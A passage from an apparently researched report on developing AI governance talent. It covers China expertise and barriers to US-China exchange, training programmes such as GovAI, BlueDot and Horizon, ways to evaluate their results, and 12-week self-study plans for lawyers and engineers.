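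The group's eight members consulted more than 50 organisations and individuals between September 2025 and January 2026, including universities, the FBI and Chinese officials, and most members visited Beijing. These consultations can identify the obstacles people report, but not how many students each one stopped. The prediction is the group's judgement, and the group did not publish a calculation of retirements. The US embassy in Beijing paid for the work. Most members have spent their careers on China, so they have a professional interest in more funding for the subject.

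USCET finds causes on both sides. China has refused visas to some scholars because of what they study, restricted research, and barred a small number of Americans from leaving the country. The United States has suspended or closed several programmes that paid for study there, including Fulbright fellowships. Some states have restricted ties so tightly that public universities have cancelled trips and banned orders of Chinese books and datasets. Many students also believe that time in China will cost them a security clearance. The report gives no figures on how often that happens, but the belief can deter applicants even if refusals are rare. If it does, the people with clearances will tend to be those who have spent the least time in China.

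These findings concern general expertise on China, and the report covers only the social sciences and humanities. A historian with two years in Chinese archives may know nothing about AI standards. The student numbers also leave out people who grew up in China or learned the language in Taiwan. There is little evidence about AI policy groups in particular, beyond the shortage of Mandarin speakers in 80,000 Hours' small survey of AI safety organisations. Counting the staff who read Chinese at the main AI policy organisations would give better evidence, and a researcher could start with their public staff pages.

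### The case for limiting exchange

Supporters of restrictions can cite real cases. USCET itself says that Chinese intelligence agents have approached American students and, in a few documented cases, recruited them. Universities also worry about technology leaks and the safety of the people researchers interview. A student who later joins an AI company or a government agency could be valuable to a foreign intelligence service long after the trip.

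The counterargument is that ignorance of China also harms national security. As China publishes less and censors more, analysts who don't travel there have less to work with. The US-China Education Trust (USCET) reports that incidents affecting American students and scholars remain extremely rare, and that rules meant for science and engineering now hinder historians and political scientists too. It recommends looser rules for the humanities and social sciences, clearer guidance on security clearances, and training before departure that covers how Chinese intelligence works.

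That compromise works badly for AI governance research. A researcher who studies how the CAC tests models is doing social science, but may need to talk to engineers about subjects that American security officials want to protect. Such a researcher might reasonably go to Beijing to study regulation, leave unpublished technical work at home, and keep a record of contacts with officials for a later clearance application.

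### Does machine translation close the gap?

Translation software lets people who don't read Chinese follow the debate in Caixin or compare a ministry's Chinese statement with the English one. It would have been enough to find out who led the September talks. It can also handle *anquan* better than many published translations do, if the user tells it to leave the word in Chinese and list the risks named nearby.

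A reader of a fluent translation may not realize that the original Chinese has a second possible meaning. The reader also needs to know whether the text is a binding rule, a plan or an adviser's opinion. Researchers could measure how much this background knowledge matters by giving the same Chinese documents to experienced China analysts and to AI policy researchers with translation software, then comparing their answers about what each document requires and who must carry it out.

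Translation software can't help with information that was never published. After ChatGPT appeared, China's leaders apparently asked the National Development and Reform Commission to coordinate AI policy, but they never announced it. Sheehan inferred the commission's role from what people told him and from the order of signatures on regulations, and he still can't confirm how the coordination works.

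## Which programmes teach these skills, and do they work?

Training programmes try to teach newcomers some of what experienced researchers learned on the job. In May 2026, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* counted roughly 15 to 20 fellowships that prepare people for governance and policy work, including only programmes concerned with catastrophic risks. It put the number of graduates each year roughly "in the mid-hundreds", but called this figure difficult to estimate. At least a few of these fellowships did not fill all their places, perhaps because too few applicants met the basic requirements.

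### Short courses

Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) runs a three-day boot camp for congressional staff. LegiStorm's *Stanford's AI boot camp continues to welcome congressional staffers* (2024) reports 24 participants in 2022, 32 in 2023 and 27 in 2024. Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists 15 sessions for August 2026, on subjects from health care to national security. Chips and computing power got one hour, which is enough to explain why chips matter but hardly enough to practise calculating a chip's total processing performance. Staff reviewed the main ideas on the second and third mornings, but the agenda lists no test.

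The boot camp reaches people who help write laws. The aide who handles AI for Representative Jay Obernolte attended a month after Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act. Most of the speakers were academics, but one of the two who spoke about chips also advises the chipmaker TSMC. Nvidia's Jensen Huang spoke at a dinner while Congress was considering location checks for Nvidia's chips. Staff can learn a lot from such people, as long as they also hear from someone who doesn't gain from selling chips.

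BlueDot Impact, which also surveys employers, offers a longer introduction. Its *Frontier AI Governance* describes a free online course of about 40 hours, which people can take in six days or six weeks without any technical qualification. Each of the six units combines four to five hours of reading and exercises with a two-hour small-group discussion. Participants study how evaluations are supposed to support policy, read a system card (a developer's published account of a model and its tests) and write briefings. They also compare proposals for governing AI and argue both sides of disputes such as whether to slow AI development.

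BlueDot Impact's *Finding Your Leverage Point* includes the course outline, and none of the unit titles mention chips, law or economics. In May 2026 the outline listed three of its five "contested questions" as unfinished, including the one on international agreements. Someone who finishes the course should be able to follow the main debates, but will need other training to check an export rule or find an agency's legal authority.

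### Fellowships and placements

Research fellowships give people time to produce something under supervision. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) runs three-month fellowships in London and Washington, where fellows carry out a research project and attend seminars with experts. A newer "applied track" is for people seeking work in communications, management or policy engagement. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* (2026) lists a salary of £12,000 and no specific requirements. Applicants who pass the written stage take a 20-minute reasoning test, and those who advance do a paid work test and an interview.

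Other research fellowships also admit people from different backgrounds. IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* (2026) lists a law student and a computer science graduate in the same cohort. ERA's ten-week programme in Cambridge has separate tracks for AI governance and technical AI governance.

Placement programmes put people in policymaking offices. The Horizon Institute for Public Service trains specialists in AI, biotechnology and other new technologies and places them in federal agencies, Congress or think tanks for up to two years, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career in Federal* (2026). TechCongress places technologists in congressional offices, and Talos prepares people for AI policy work in Europe. Horizon also runs a remote programme from September to May for people who can't move to Washington, described in La Follette School's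 *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026). The programme accepts mid-career professionals, academics, and policy specialists who want to move into AI.

| Programme | Length | Who can enter | Recent intake | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford boot camp | 3 days | House and Senate staff | 27 in 2024 | No test on the agenda |
| BlueDot course | 40 hours | No technical qualification needed | Small groups | 25% in "impactful roles" within six months |
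| GovAI fellowship | 3 months | No specific requirements, but several selection tests | 81 in 2025 | About 60% in a longer-term governance role a year later |
| Horizon Fellowship | Up to 2 years | Specialists in emerging technology | 35 in 2026 | 100% placed |

### What the results show

Horizon's perfect placement record is weak evidence of how well it teaches. The fellowship consists of a placement, so the record shows that Horizon found a host for everyone it accepted. The figure comes from a job advertisement, Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Senior Program Associate Accelerator Fellowship* (2026), which also reports that more than 80 fellows have taken full-time placements since 2022. Its claim that a "large majority" of alumni stay in policy and public service is more informative, but the advertisement gives no number.

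GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) reports 18,000 applications and 81 fellows (74 in the director's introduction), or about one place for every 220 applications. People selected this way would probably have done well without the fellowship, and many already wanted to work in the field. GovAI says the other 40 percent of its alumni mostly went on to further study, temporary roles or work in other fields.

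*Do AI safety talent programmes work* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) audited 17 programmes, including Horizon, Talos, BlueDot and ERA. Thomas-Walters is an evaluation specialist with no stake in any of them. None of the programmes had published results for a comparison group, and only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their results. BlueDot didn't define "impactful roles" or say how many graduates its 25 percent covered. Talos published its success figure, 58 of 83 alumni, only in an appeal for donations. GovAI was not among the 17, but its 60 percent figure has no comparison group either.

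Counting graduates also overstates how many people enter the field, because some attend several programmes. Clay's *Where do AI safety fellows go* covers 647 current and former fellows from nine programmes, and more than a tenth of them went on to another fellowship. Thirteen moved directly between GovAI and ERA. A second fellowship may teach something new, or it may mean that the first didn't lead to a job.

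Thomas-Walters suggests comparing applicants who barely got in with those who narrowly missed out. The programmes already have their applicants' scores, and researchers could look up most people's jobs in public profiles 18 months later. If 60 percent of the fellows and 45 percent of the rejected applicants were working in governance by then, the fellowship would have added about 15 percentage points, not 60. With 80 people in each group, however, chance could shift that difference by about 15 points in either direction. Combining five programmes of that size would reduce the margin to about 7 points.

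In the comments, Ryan Kidd of MATS objected that the main aim is to get talented people into the field sooner, which a count of who eventually gets there would miss. Thomas-Walters replied that researchers can also measure how long people take to find their first job. A commenter from another programme, ML4Good, expected the top three participants to have more impact than the other 12 combined, so a comparison at the cutoff would leave out the people who matter most. But the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, and nobody has the data to say which consideration matters more.

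A programme that changes who gets a job may not improve the work if the employer would otherwise have hired someone just as good. Thomas-Walters proposes asking hiring managers who else was in the final group and what they would have done without the successful candidate. Some employers may also value the programmes because they screen applicants, which would save employers from assessing hundreds of people themselves, even if the fellows learned nothing.

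### Testing what people learned

A test could measure directly whether a graduate can spot a bad chip metric or a missing legal power, which job records can't show. An examiner could write a policy memo with 24 numbered claims, eight of them false, and ask each reader to mark exactly eight claims they think are false. Someone guessing would find between two and three of the false claims on average, and would find six or more only about once in 200 attempts. Requiring exactly eight answers stops people from scoring well by marking every claim.

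Fellows and near-miss applicants would take one version of the test when they apply and another after the programme ends. If fellows improved from four correct answers to seven, and the near-miss group from four to six, the programme would account for about one of the fellows' three extra answers. The rest could come from practice, reading or a job. Participants should be free to use AI tools, as they would at work, since a graduate who adds nothing to what the software finds has not gained much skill at checking.

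The cost would be small. One commenter on the audit suggested paying rejected applicants $50 each to answer a survey. At that rate, paying 80 people to take two tests each would cost $8,000, while GovAI spent $11.9 million in 2025.

A memo test measures only the ability to check claims. Horizon's fellows may benefit more from learning how an office works and whom to call, which a host could judge better than an examiner. A programme should therefore decide what it aims to teach before it sees any results, and publish that choice.

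### Learning inside government

Governments can also hire people who already have the skills, or train their existing staff. 80,000 Hours points technical people to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops benchmarks and standards, and to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Contractors do technical work for intelligence agencies, but their staff need security clearances. Frontier AI companies pay technical staff much more than governments do, and the gap widens with seniority, so an agency may struggle to keep the experts it trains.

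Agencies that need specialist knowledge only occasionally can also rely on expert advisers, such as BIS's technical advisory committees, though officials still have to know when to ask them. The EU's AI Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts, which can alert the AI Office to a general-purpose model it considers dangerous.

Secondments, in which an employee works temporarily for another organisation, let people learn the job while doing it. GovAI has sent staff to the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and to the OECD. GovAI also runs a 12-week part-time policy course, which 16 people completed in 2025, and planned a round for US congressional and executive-branch staff in autumn 2026. In the survey after the 2025 course, 90 percent of respondents said they would strongly recommend it, but that doesn't show how much they learned.

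The EU has tried to make some training compulsory. From February 2025, Article 4 of the AI Act required organisations that supply or use AI systems to take steps to give their staff sufficient "AI literacy". That November, the European Commission proposed dropping this duty and instead requiring itself and member states to encourage such training. The Act was amended in July 2026, so employers need to check the article's current wording. Even the original duty set no syllabus or exam, and it covered only how to use AI systems well. A hospital could have complied by teaching nurses when to distrust a diagnostic tool, which wouldn't prepare anyone to write rules for frontier models.

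### Two 12-week plans

Someone who can't get a fellowship can learn a good deal alone in about six hours a week. A lawyer mainly needs practice with numbers and tests:

| Weeks | Work | Output someone can check |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Calculate training times and chip metrics from specification sheets | A spreadsheet that gives 15,832 for the H100's total processing performance and 2,368 for the H20's |
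| 3–4 | Study compute thresholds, distillation and post-training | One page listing the technical assumptions behind an existing AI law, with an observation that would disprove each |
| 5–8 | Ask a small open-weight model the same 30 questions ten times each, using an AI tool to write the code | A table of success rates, with code that an engineer can rerun |
| 9–10 | Read one developer's system card | A list of its tests for one dangerous ability, who ran them, how many attempts they made, and what the card leaves out |
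| 11–12 | Rewrite one clause of a testing law | The clause, with an engineer's list of ways to pass the test without being safe |

The model exercise takes the most time because it teaches things people can't learn from reading. A lawyer who grades 300 answers by hand will see a model answer the same question correctly once and incorrectly another time, and will have to decide whether a half-correct answer counts as correct.

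An engineer needs practice with institutions. Horizon's free website, Emerging Tech Policy, explains how Congress, agencies and think tanks work.

| Weeks | Work | Output someone can check |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Learn how acts, bills, orders and agency rules differ | The current legal status of ten AI policy documents, checked against official records |
| 3–4 | Find the legal power behind a proposal of the engineer's own | The exact section an agency would rely on, and the best argument that it doesn't apply, marked by a lawyer |
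| 5–6 | Estimate what the proposal would cost and must achieve | A break-even calculation that another person can reproduce |
| 7–9 | Respond to a proposed rule that is open for comment | A filed comment with replacement wording for one sentence |
| 10–11 | Identify everyone who could block the proposal | A list of offices, with a dated prediction of what one of them will do next |
| 12 | Turn the work into a two-page memo | The memo, with a former official's corrections |

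The comment has a reader outside the engineer's own circle, and a final rule should show whether the agency answered it.

A lawyer and an engineer can also use the 24-claim memo to test each other in the first and last weeks. The engineer might include the false claim that a model can't do a task if it fails ten attempts in a row. The lawyer might falsely write that an executive order can override a California law. Each should give a source for every correct answer so that they can settle disputes about the marking.
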